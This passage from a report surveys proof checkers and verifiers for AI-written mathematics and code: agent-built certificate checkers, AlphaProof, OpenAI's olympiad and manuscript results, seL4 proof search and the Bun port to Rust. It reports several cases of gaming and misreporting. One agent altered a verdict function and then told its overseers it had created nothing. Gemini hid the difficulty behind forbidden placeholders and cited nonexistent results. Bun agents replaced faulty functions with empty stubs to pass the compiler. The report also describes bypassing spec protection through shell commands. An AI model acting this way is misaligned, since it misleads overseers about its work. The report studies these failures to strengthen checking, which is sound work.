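| Answer-set checker | 1,944 | 75 s | 545 s |
| SMT checker | 1,394 | 1,291 s | 743 s |
| LRAT checker | 195 | 18 s | 32 s |
| 17 example packages | 193 | 21 s | 26 s |
| Total | 3,726 | 1,405 s | 1,345 s |

In total, certification took about as long as verification, but largely because Verus verified the SMT checker unusually slowly. For the rest of the code, certification took more than five times as long as verification. Philipp measured the times on a laptop that was also doing other work, so they are approximate.

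The project tested only code it had written itself. About 95% of the queries came from its three checkers. The example packages came from an earlier tutorial and from small programs an agent wrote to explore Verus's features. Philipp accepts that the result shows only that the format covers the code it was built for.

The third type of certificate is for *answer-set programming*, in which users describe a problem with rules and a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy them, with no fact justified only by circular reasoning. A security analyst might use it to find out whether any attack on a protocol exists or which countermeasures cost least. The agents modified a solver called clingo to write certificates for answers such as "no attack exists" and "this is the cheapest set". The modified solver rejected 322 of 16,015 runs because those runs used unsupported options. Both checkers accepted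 the proofs from 15,662 of the remaining 15,693 runs, and the other 31 produced no valid proof. The agents had used the same families of problems as an acceptance test during development, so these problems were not new either.

### Defects in existing tools

None of Z3's answers to Verus turned out to be wrong. But when the project tested other tools against its checkers and other independent programs, it found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers.

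The proof checkers were lrat-check, lrat-trim and drat-trim. lrat-check accepted an empty clause with no hints as a refutation of a satisfiable formula, a bug that someone had already reported. drat-trim read a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it read −010 as −8 and found a contradiction between "x₈" and "not x₁₀".

Four of the solvers (Z3, clasp, Boolector and Bitwuzla) returned "unsatisfiable" for satisfiable problems. One of Z3's errors concerned a set B that contains 0, has no elements other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four elements when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but Z3 in its default configuration reported that no such set exists. The solver in clingo, clasp, also reported suboptimal solutions as optimal.

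Sundance had a different kind of defect. SMT-LIB lets a user add an assumption temporarily and then withdraw it, but Sundance ignored the withdrawal. Given x = 1 as a withdrawn assumption and x = 2 as a current one, it reported "unsatisfiable" and produced a proof that x cannot equal both. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted this proof, which was valid but for a different problem. A checker can catch this error only by reading the original query and confirming that the proof starts from assumptions still in force.

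Philipp reported most of the defects to the tools' developers on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's developers had fixed both reported problems, and Z3's developers had closed all three reports, two with a fix.

### What the agents' own tests missed

The program that matches queries to Verus's intermediate code depends on a specification of what that code means. This specification failed four of its six independent reviews before the project froze it, although the agents' own program had reported full success every time.

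The reviewers found axioms that allowed false conclusions and different names that the specification did not distinguish. In the fourth review, they built a complete attack in which two parts of the system read a specially written symbol differently, so the system reported a false result as both matched and certified. The agents then made both parts read symbols the same way and found no disagreement between them on two million generated and altered inputs.

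The project also introduced small errors into finished code to test whether verification would detect them. Of 492 altered programs that still compiled, verification rejected 396, or 80.5%. Many of the other 96 changes didn't harm soundness. For example, 32 made a checker reject more certificates, which the specifications allow because they don't require completeness.

Errors in the code that prints the verdict were more serious. Six altered programs all passed verification, including one that printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. After the agents extended the verified part of the program to cover the choice of verdict, those six and 17 others like them failed verification.

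Unverified code did worse. The agents' tests for the bit-vector parser, which reads bit-vector and floating-point queries, missed 15 of 18 deliberate errors. Three of these could have led to false results, including one that read "greater than" as "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which caught all 18.

Philipp also tested the rules meant to keep the agents honest. The software that protected specifications blocked changes made with an editor but not those made with ordinary shell commands. All seven kinds of empty or meaningless test passed. In an earlier attempt at this experiment, Philipp had told agents to deceive the system, but their safety training made most of them refuse or stop. One altered the function that prints the verdict, then said in its final report that it had created nothing. The project closed the gaps it found, and every attack in its list failed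 when repeated. A new attack might still succeed, and the protections still run under the same user account as the agents.

### What users still have to trust

The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and verified Rust, while a person has to review about 5,000 lines of specifications and their copies. This greatly reduces the work of checking if the review is good. But Philipp is the only author, and almost all the reviewing agents ran on the same model as the agents that wrote the code. They worked in separate sessions but may still have overlooked the same errors. Nobody has proved that the copies in Verus match the Isabelle originals, and no person has read the parsers, some of which have no proof of correctness.

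Users also have to trust the front end of Verus, which translates Rust into the intermediate code. Philipp knows of three bugs in the version used, each of which lets Verus accept a proof of a false statement. Verus mistranslates the program or checks it incorrectly before it sends a query to Z3. The query is unsatisfiable, so Z3's result is correct and the project's checkers certify it. The bugs don't undermine the checkers themselves, since the versions generated by Isabelle don't depend on Verus. But if someone uses Verus on another program, a certificate doesn't protect them from these bugs.

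## Proof assistants as judges of AI-written mathematics

Philipp's agents wrote proofs about programs, but other AI systems prove theorems in ordinary mathematics. A proof assistant checks their proofs. Since 2024, such systems have solved olympiad problems this way and, later, some open research problems.

A proof checker can do three jobs for an AI system that writes proofs. It can provide a *training reward* that determines which attempts the network learns from. It can act as a *search filter*, rejecting bad steps while the system is still looking for a proof. It can also provide *final assurance* by confirming the finished proof for anyone who wants to rely on it. A system may use a checker for only one of these jobs, but AlphaProof uses Lean for all three.

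### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

People usually write Lean proofs with *tactics*, commands that each change what remains to be proved. To derive "Q and P" from "P and Q", for example, one tactic splits the goal into Q and P, and further tactics prove each of them. The kernel then checks the complete proof that the tactics built.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving a theorem in Lean as a single-player game. A position consists of the current assumptions and goals, and a move is a tactic. The game ends when Lean verifies a proof or the computing budget runs out. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the position, proposes several tactics and estimates how many steps are left.

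AlphaProof builds a tree of positions. It runs each proposed tactic in Lean, discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same position. To decide where to continue, it gives each tactic a score:

0.99^(steps left − 1) + bonus

The first term is 1 for a goal that is one step from completion and about 0.37 for a goal that is 100 steps away. The bonus favours tactics the search has rarely tried. If a goal has split into parts, the search gives priority to the part that looks hardest. Every part needs a proof, so work on the easy parts would be wasted if the hardest turned out to be impossible.

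Unlike the neural theorem provers of 2017, AlphaProof keeps the yes-or-no steps of ordinary logic and uses its neural network only to choose which steps to try. During the search, Lean immediately discards the steps that fail.

### Training on Lean's verdicts

Hubert and colleagues first trained AlphaProof's network on general code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples of tactics from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs. Learning by trial and error required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so they trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, a task known as *autoformalization*. The model translated each of about a million problems many times, producing about 80 million Lean statements.

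Many of these translations are probably wrong. In tests, the translator's single best attempt was correct for 60% of 50 olympiad problems and 64% of 50 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These errors do little harm in training. If the translator turns "n² + n is even for every whole number n" into "n² + n is odd for every whole number n", AlphaProof can disprove the new statement with n = 1 and learn from the disproof. But a proof can't give final assurance about the original problem unless the translation is correct.

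The system gives priority to statements that are new or that it has solved on only some recent attempts. For each attempt, it chooses at random whether to try to prove or disprove the statement. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. If a goal splits, only the longest branch counts, so two four-step branches score better than a seven-step branch and a one-step branch. The network trains only on proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified.

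The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (TPUs are Google's AI chips). The main training took about 80,000, equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs for 20 days. As it trained, AlphaProof solved a growing share of problems it had never seen, with the same limit on search for each problem. This is direct evidence that Lean's proof checks work as a training reward.

AlphaProof can continue training while it works on a hard problem. Gemini and some simpler programs generate hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove these along with the original, and trains on its successes. Hubert and colleagues compare the results with those of two other Lean provers from 2025, which both mix explanations in ordinary language with Lean code.

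| System | Computing per problem | miniF2F (school competitions) | Past olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | Not given | 80.7% | Not given | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Not given | 88.9% | Not given | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, trained on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

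The miniF2F scores are not strictly comparable, because AlphaProof's score comes from a corrected version of the test. AlphaProof's results also varied by subject. Even with the largest budget, it solved 75.7% of the past olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, according to Hubert and colleagues.

### The 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem (problems 1, 2 and 6). Only five contestants solved problem 6. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved problem 4, a geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, 21 of them from AlphaProof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024)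 reports that this was one point below the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

The systems worked under different conditions from the students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof spent two to three days training on variants of each problem it solved. Experts also translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Problem 5 was so hard to formalize that they had not managed it by the end of the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalized Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved, so human translation may not have been essential to the result.

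Those three problems required contestants to find an answer and prove it. For each, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove every candidate in a search of up to ten minutes, so Lean helped to filter whole answers as well as single steps. AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

Lean's kernel verified the proofs before the judges saw them. The judges, mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, then gave each solution full marks under the olympiad's rules. AlphaProof's standard final check also confirms that a proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three usual ones. The assurance this provides depends on the correctness of the kernel, in which people found errors in 2026, and of the problem's formal statement.

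### When symbolic software does the reasoning

Mathlib lacked much of the geometry that olympiad problems need, so AlphaProof could not attempt problem 4. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives facts about a figure by fixed rules. If the engine doesn't reach the conclusion, the language model adds a point or line to the figure, and the engine runs again.

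Problem 4 asked for a proof that two angles in a figure add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E so that angle AEB is a right angle, where A and B are two corners of the triangle. This created pairs of similar triangles that led to the conclusion. The system solved the problem 19 seconds after it received the formal version.

AlphaGeometry's engine does much of the reasoning, whereas a proof checker only checks a finished proof. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the olympiad geometry problems of the previous 25 years, against 53% for the first version. The newer version had an engine about 100 times as fast and a language model trained on about ten times as much artificial data, so the increase doesn't show how much the engine contributed.

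Symbolic reasoning plays a part in AlphaProof too, because some tactics are powerful programs. One of its proofs solves a problem from the 2020 olympiad, about numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1. The task is to show that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1

The proof has two main steps. The first applies a standard inequality between geometric and arithmetic means to show that aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second calls `nlinarith`, a Mathlib tactic that searches for a way to combine known inequalities into the required one. AlphaProof's network chose the standard inequality and supplied some hints, but `nlinarith` found the combination.

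Symbolic tools also do some of the reasoning in these systems, so trust in a result depends on whether a separate program checks it. An error in `nlinarith` could make AlphaProof miss a proof, but the kernel would reject any invalid proof the tactic produced. If AlphaGeometry's engine applied a wrong rule, the error could end up in the finished proof unless someone checked the proof separately.

AlphaGeometry, like other systems that leave the derivation to an outside solver, is evidence against the strict view that logic has scaled only as a checker. Its engine avoids the drawbacks of differentiable logic, but it works only in geometry and with a limited vocabulary.

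### Open problems in Lean

A proof checker can check new proofs as well as proofs for Olympiad problems, which have known solutions. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* using AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind framework in which a general language model writes the proof.

In the simplest version, Gemini 3.1 Pro receives a Lean file with a theorem and the word `sorry`, which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. Gemini edits the file, Lean compiles it, and Gemini uses any error messages to edit it again. At the end, a separate program, SafeVerify, checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof contains no new axioms. The proof counts only if no placeholders are left. In the fullest version, several copies of Gemini work on a shared collection of partial proofs, which a cheaper model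 ranks by how promising they look. This version can also pass smaller gaps to AlphaProof.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the fullest version of the system on all 353 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators that volunteers had stated in Lean. It solved nine, and people compared each of those nine Lean statements with the original problem. The researchers also used Gemini to formalize 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The system proved 44 that a manual review found to be correctly stated and previously unproven.

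One of the nine problems involves two sets of whole numbers. The first contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, ...), and the second contains those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, ...). The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of a number from each set always make up at least some fixed share of the numbers up to N, however large N becomes. The system proved that they don't. In one attempt, AlphaProof filled all but one of the gaps in Gemini's plan. Gemini then broke the remaining gap into three smaller claims, which AlphaProof proved.

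AlphaProof was not essential. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the simplest version on the same nine problems, and it solved them all. The fullest version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems but cost about twice as much on the rest. AlphaProof alone solved none, although it ran without the training on variants that had helped it at the olympiad. The simplest version also solved none when it used smaller Gemini models.

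This supports Lean as a search filter for a strong general model and weakens the case for a network trained specially on Lean's verdicts. But the fullest version had already solved all nine problems, so the comparison doesn't show how the simplest version would have done on the other 344. Every version that used Gemini also used Lean, so the effect of the error messages is unknown. The reported costs, a few hundred dollars for each solved problem, exclude the failed attempts on the rest.

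Those failures show why final assurance matters. The system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper claim that restated the theorem in slightly different words, then left a placeholder for its proof, even when the instructions forbade this. In other cases, it left a placeholder for a claim it described as an established result, though no such result existed. A human reader might have believed either kind of proof, but neither could pass a check that allows no placeholders.

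Other groups soon used the same formal statements. In August 2026, Adamczewski reported in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* that the best general model settled 147 of the same 492 conjectures. He accepted only Lean proofs of a conjecture or its negation. This count isn't directly comparable with the earlier 44, which left out proofs of badly stated or already proven conjectures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 open conjectures in Lean. The test needs no answer key because Lean can check any proof or disproof that a model submits.

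In October 2026, *h1* (2026) reported Lean proofs for eight targets from the same public collection as the Erdős problems, two of them after its developers corrected the formal statement. One proof shows that nine ten-level quantum systems can be in a joint state in which any four, taken alone, look completely random. The developers also rejected proofs that use `native_decide`, a command that makes a proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Applying this rule to another prover, AxProverBase, removed 35 accepted proofs across nine runs. The number of theorems credited to a system therefore depends partly on how much software its evaluators are willing to trust.

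### Olympiad gold without a checker

The best evidence that AI systems can do without proof checkers comes from the 2025 olympiad. An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). It worked within the students' time limits, used no tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's researchers said the model had received very little olympiad-specific training. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that Google DeepMind's systems have also reached gold level.

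This model did better than the 2024 systems, took hours instead of days, and didn't need anyone to translate the problems. Its result shows that a search filter is unnecessary at this level and makes it doubtful that a formal training reward is necessary. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said of long proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* explains that he meant checking proofs during training. OpenAI apparently found a way around this problem, but it didn't publish its method, so outsiders can't tell which signals the model learned from or whether any came from a formal checker.

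Three former medallists graded the olympiad proofs for OpenAI, so the result is not evidence against the need for final assurance. Grading six answers to problems with known solutions takes much less work than reviewing new research. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

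Many research results now begin in ordinary language and reach Lean only later. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of ten results from an early version of its Astra model. Astra found the solutions, people used it to write them up, and it then formalized them. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system built for this last step. The system formalized seven theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems, in about 27,000 lines of Lean with no placeholders. One of the papers included a result that Aletheia, a system based on Gemini, had found on its own in ordinary language. Aristotle, a commercial Lean system, failed on both papers after tens of hours. In such projects, the checker plays no part in the discovery, but it gives readers a reason to believe the result that doesn't depend on the model or on referees.

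### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly every result came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question about how well computers can approximate the solutions of hard problems.

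Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated manuscripts had a Lean formalization. Someone found a sign error in a proof, and OpenAI withdrew three of the original 722 manuscripts the day after publication, leaving 719. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Lean reliably catches sign errors in the steps that a formal proof covers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without formal proofs could contain issues.

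With so many attempts, even reviewers who rarely accept a wrong proof could accept several, whereas a sound checker would accept none. Readers need to check only two things in the formalized part of the release: that the formal statements and definitions match the claims, and that Lean accepts the proofs without extra axioms. They have to follow every argument in the rest.

A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new or important. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system solved two questions that Erdős and a co-author posed in 1970 and several mathematicians had since worked on. After the proofs became public, it emerged that a small change to a construction in the original paper would have answered both.

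## Compilers, type checkers and verifiers for AI-written code

Programmers ran automatic checks on code long before language models wrote any. The same checks can be run on AI-written code, but some prove far more than others. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, rejects code that breaks the rules of its language. Test suites run a program on chosen inputs. Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus try to prove that a program meets a written specification on every input the specification allows.

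### Six checks on one function

Binary search looks for a value x in a sorted list. It compares x with the middle element, discards the half that can't contain x, and repeats. For a list *a* with n elements, numbered from 0, it works like this:

```
low = 0, high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] = x: return mid
    if a[mid] < x: low = mid + 1
    else: high = mid - 1
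return -1
```

A result of −1 means that x isn't in the list. The table lists six checks on such a function, from weakest to strongest. The last column gives an error that each check catches but the previous one misses.

| Check | What acceptance proves | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text is a program in the language | A missing bracket |
| Type checker | Every operation receives the kind of value it expects | Returning the words "not found" where the caller expects a number |
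| Memory-safety rules, as in Rust | The program never uses memory it has no right to use | Returning a reference to an element of a list that the program has already deleted |
| Tests | The answers were right for the inputs tried | Writing "low < high" in the second line, which misses 5 in the list ⟨5⟩ |
| Contracts | The stated conditions hold for every permitted input | A sum low + high that is too large for an integer variable |
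| Full specification | The answer is always right | Giving up after 20 rounds |

Rust enforces memory safety partly before the program runs and partly while it runs. Its compiler rejects code in which a reference to a list outlives the list, but a program that uses an index outside the list is stopped only when it tries to do so. Programmers can also mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which lets them use operations that the compiler doesn't check for safety. They must then guarantee that safety themselves.

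Tests are hard to place in this order because they cover only the inputs that somebody tried. A C program can pass all its tests and still read forbidden memory on another input. A quiz in Communications of the ACM gave readers six versions of binary search. One failing input was enough to refute each of the five faulty versions, but readers had to find an argument that the sixth was correct.

The overflow error in the table is famous. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reports that a binary search in Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* was wrong, although Bentley had proved it correct and tested it. sysdesign-wiki's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2025) notes that Java's standard library contained the same error, in code that Bloch had written. A 32-bit integer can hold numbers up to 2,147,483,647. If low and high are both 1.1 billion, their sum wraps round to a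 negative number, and the program looks for an element at a negative position. This can only happen with lists of more than about a billion elements, which hardly anyone tested. Bentley's proof treated low and high as ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit.

A verifier that models 32-bit numbers finds the error without a billion-element list, because it searches over the possible values of low and high. SBV, a library that checks programs with SMT solvers, includes the faulty line as an example and reports the overflow in the addition. Writing low + (high − low)/2 avoids the overflow. An early fix for C converted the sum to an unsigned number after the addition, when the overflow had already occurred. OzLabs' *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006) argues that this fix missed the root of the problem.

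Contracts and full specifications use the same tools but differ in how much the programmer states. A contract might require that no sum overflows, that every index is inside the list, and that any returned position other than −1 contains x. A binary search that stops after 20 rounds and returns −1 if it hasn't found x meets this contract. Tests on short lists don't expose the error, because 20 rounds are enough to search any list of up to 1,048,575 elements. The full specification adds that the program always finishes and returns −1 only if x isn't in the list.

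To prove this, a verifier needs a loop invariant. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, give three conditions that an invariant must meet. For binary search, a suitable invariant is "if x is in the list, its position is between low and high":

1. It holds before the first round, because low and high then enclose the whole list.
2. Every round preserves it. If a[mid] is less than x, so is everything before it in a sorted list, and setting low to mid + 1 discards no position that could contain x. The other case is similar.
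3. It implies the required result when the loop ends. At that point low is greater than high, no positions are left between them, and x can't be in the list.

Proving that the loop finishes requires a separate argument that the gap between low and high shrinks in every round. An SMT solver can routinely check these steps, but finding the invariant is hard, and no program can do it for every loop.

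### From source code to machine code

A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler translates it correctly. Researchers have developed three ways to deal with this.

The first is to check the machine code directly. Necula and Lee proposed this in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) for operating systems that accept programs from untrusted sources. The operating system publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the network packet it receives. The supplier of a program attaches a formal proof that its machine code obeys the policy. The operating system uses the machine code to compute a formula stating that the code obeys the policy, then checks that the proof establishes this formula. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula changes and the old proof will normally fail, unless the altered code is still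 safe.

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) presented the general method. The earlier experiments used packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. Loading a filter and checking its proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filter could then run inside the operating system at full speed, without run-time safety checks. Producing the proofs was the main difficulty, but Necula and Lee fully automated it for these filters. The proofs covered only safety, so a filter that discarded every packet could still have passed.

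*Translation validation*, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced in 1998, checks the compiler's output each time the compiler runs. A separate program, the validator, compares the source code with the output and tries to prove that they behave the same way. Suppose a compiler replaces the division in (high − low)/2 with a faster operation that shifts the binary digits one place right. Both give 3 when high − low is 7, but when it is −3, division in C gives −1 and the shift gives −2. The validator uses an SMT solver to look for values of low and high that make the results differ. The query must include the loop's condition that low is at most high, since otherwise the solver returns a case like −3 and the validator rejects a correct translation.

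The third way is to verify the compiler itself. CompCert, a compiler for C, comes with a proof in Rocq. In outline, the proof shows that the assembly code CompCert produces behaves as the source program does, provided the C standard defines the source program's behaviour. The proof covers every program, so users don't have to check individual translations, but CompCert's developers have to extend it whenever they change the compiler. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested several C compilers on random programs. They found translation errors in all of them, but those in CompCert were in parts of the compiler that the proof didn't yet cover.

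These methods can also be combined. CompCert uses an unverified program to choose which values to keep in the processor's registers, and a verified validator checks the choice. The seL4 project used translation validation to extend its proof about C code to the machine code produced by GCC, an unverified compiler.

### Checking code while a model writes it

A checker can also guide a model while it writes. Language models write code in tokens, which are fragments of a few characters. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one. *Type-constrained decoding* first rules out every token that cannot lead to a correctly typed program.

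A type checker that constrains a model as it writes code has to judge unfinished expressions. Suppose a function has to return a number and the model has written "return name", where `name` contains text. The types don't match yet, but the model might continue with ".length", which gives the number of characters. The checker therefore has to search for operations that lead from the current type to the required one. Niels Mündler and colleagues built such a checker for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, and reported in 2025 that it more than halved compilation errors on two common sets of programming problems. A program written this way can still contain errors such as a wrong loop condition. The constraint also can't undo earlier choices, so it may force the model to complete a bad line in a way that is correctly typed but useless.

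A *repair loop*, like the one between Gemini and Lean in AlphaProof Nexus, returns the checker's errors to the model for another attempt. It works with any checker that reports errors, and with models that the designer can't modify. Pirzada and colleagues use such a loop to find invariants for C programs. Their system, VerIbmc, first generates comparisons between pairs of the program's variables and constants, such as "low is at least 0", without using a language model. It keeps those that the verifier ESBMC can prove. A language model then proposes further invariants, and ESBMC checks each one.

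If a proposal fails, VerIbmc tests its parts separately. For binary search, a model might propose "0 ≤ low, and high < n, and low ≤ high". The third part is false once no positions are left to search, so ESBMC rejects the whole proposal. VerIbmc keeps the first two parts and gives the model what has been proved so far.

Pirzada and colleagues tested five models that people can run on their own computers. With the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, VerIbmc proved 431 of 499 problems (86.4%). VerIbmc solved 75 problems without using a language model. The facts proved in advance helped the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, the most, raising its total from 307 problems to 342. If no proposal succeeds in time, the system reports "unknown".

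### Proof search on seL4

Because seL4's proofs took people so long to write, they are a natural test of whether AI can reduce that work. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained a small language model on 181,887 steps from existing seL4 proofs. The search is much like AlphaProof's. The model proposes 128 next steps for each position, and Isabelle tries them. Simple rules repair some rejected steps, for instance by replacing a theorem name that doesn't exist with a similar one that does.

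The system then removes positions that duplicate others or that have a counterexample. One of the theorems concerns whether adding two machine numbers gives the same result as ordinary addition, the question behind the binary search bug. The model proposed 8,445 steps for it. About 44% led to duplicates and about half of the rest to false goals, which left roughly 2,200. The system ranks the remaining positions by the probabilities the model gave to the steps and continues from the best ones. If the search fails, it passes the 16 best positions to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls conventional provers and SMT solvers.

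| Method | Theorems proved | Share of theorems | Share of proof lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVEL, a model trained to write whole proofs | 219 | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| Sledgehammer alone | 1,124 | 40.3% | 15.0% |
| The system of He and colleagues | 2,167 | 77.6% | 36.2% |

The last two columns differ because the system mostly proves theorems with short proofs. It proved about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines. The 77.6% may also be slightly too high. He and colleagues elsewhere count 692 unsolved theorems, which would make the rate about 76%.

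Much of the success comes from the symbolic tools. On a sample of 200 theorems, the general model DeepSeek v3.2 proved 5.5% on its own and 12.5% with the search. Showing it similar proofs and relevant theorems raised this to 33%, and adding Sledgehammer raised it to 52%. The full system, with its small trained model, proved 70% of the same sample. On one set of theorems that the system failed to prove, Isabelle rejected about 70% of the small model's 7.77 million attempted steps, and most of the errors were references to things that didn't exist.

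He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save experts 71.1% of the work of writing proofs. They simulated this by giving the system the first part of a human-written proof and measuring how much of the proof it needed before it could finish the rest. An expert working on a new theorem doesn't have a correct first part to supply, so the real saving would probably be smaller. The system was also given all the theorem statements and supporting libraries, and choosing these is a large part of a verification project. However, it used a model with only 7 billion parameters, and He and colleagues suggest that stronger models could plan the longer proofs.

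### Writing the program and the proof

seL4's code already existed. Other benchmarks give a model a specification and ask it for both the program and the proof. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published one with 12,504 specifications. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% of those in Verus and 27% of those in Lean. The problems differ between languages, so these rates don't measure the languages alone. But Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an SMT solver, while a Lean user usually has to write more of it. On an older and easier benchmark, where the model only adds missing annotations to finished Dafny programs, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

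Those figures predate the models of 2026 and mostly cover short programs. Agents have since produced much larger verified programs, including lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and Philipp's certificate checkers in Verus. Single projects like these show what agents can do when a determined person directs them, but not how often they succeed.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Most software has no formal specification, and its developers rely on the compiler and tests. The largest public example of AI-written code checked this way is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, language-model agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days.

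Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the rewrite aimed to remove whole classes of memory error. Zig leaves it to programmers to free memory at the right time, and Bun's developers kept finding places where the program used memory it had already freed, freed it twice or forgot to free it. In safe Rust, the compiler rejects the first two mistakes, and most memory is freed automatically. Sumner has an interest in the outcome because he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and whose model did the translation, but his account is unusually detailed about what went wrong.

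He first had Claude write a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust and a table of how long each piece of data must stay in memory. After a trial with three files, up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the code and two others looked for errors. The result didn't compile. Once the code was divided into separate packages, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through package by package.

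At one point the agents made code compile by replacing faulty functions with empty ones, a mild case of gaming a checker. An empty function can pass a type checker but will usually fail a test. Sumner changed the instructions, and the agents moved on to the test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so worked with either version. Within two days of the first full run, failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The suite eventually passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. On one Linux system it contained 60,624 tests and made about 1.39 million comparisons. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

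He says that the team didn't skip or delete any tests. Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* claim that some tests were altered so that the Rust version would pass. Both could be true, since altering a test is different from skipping or deleting it, but Techzine gives no evidence for the critics' claim.

Sumner says that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has included the Rust version since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found the version number of a then-unreleased Bun release in his copy. Bun (2026) announced the stable release, Bun 1.4, on 20 August.

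### What the compiler and tests missed in Bun

By July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 errors that the translation had introduced. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One Zig assertion, a statement that a condition should hold, contained a function call that added a file to the list Bun's development server uses to update a web page while someone edits it. Zig runs the call in every version of the program, but Rust removes the corresponding assertion, along with the call, from the version that users receive. The Rust code compiled and worked in the developers' debugging version, but page updates failed in some users' projects.

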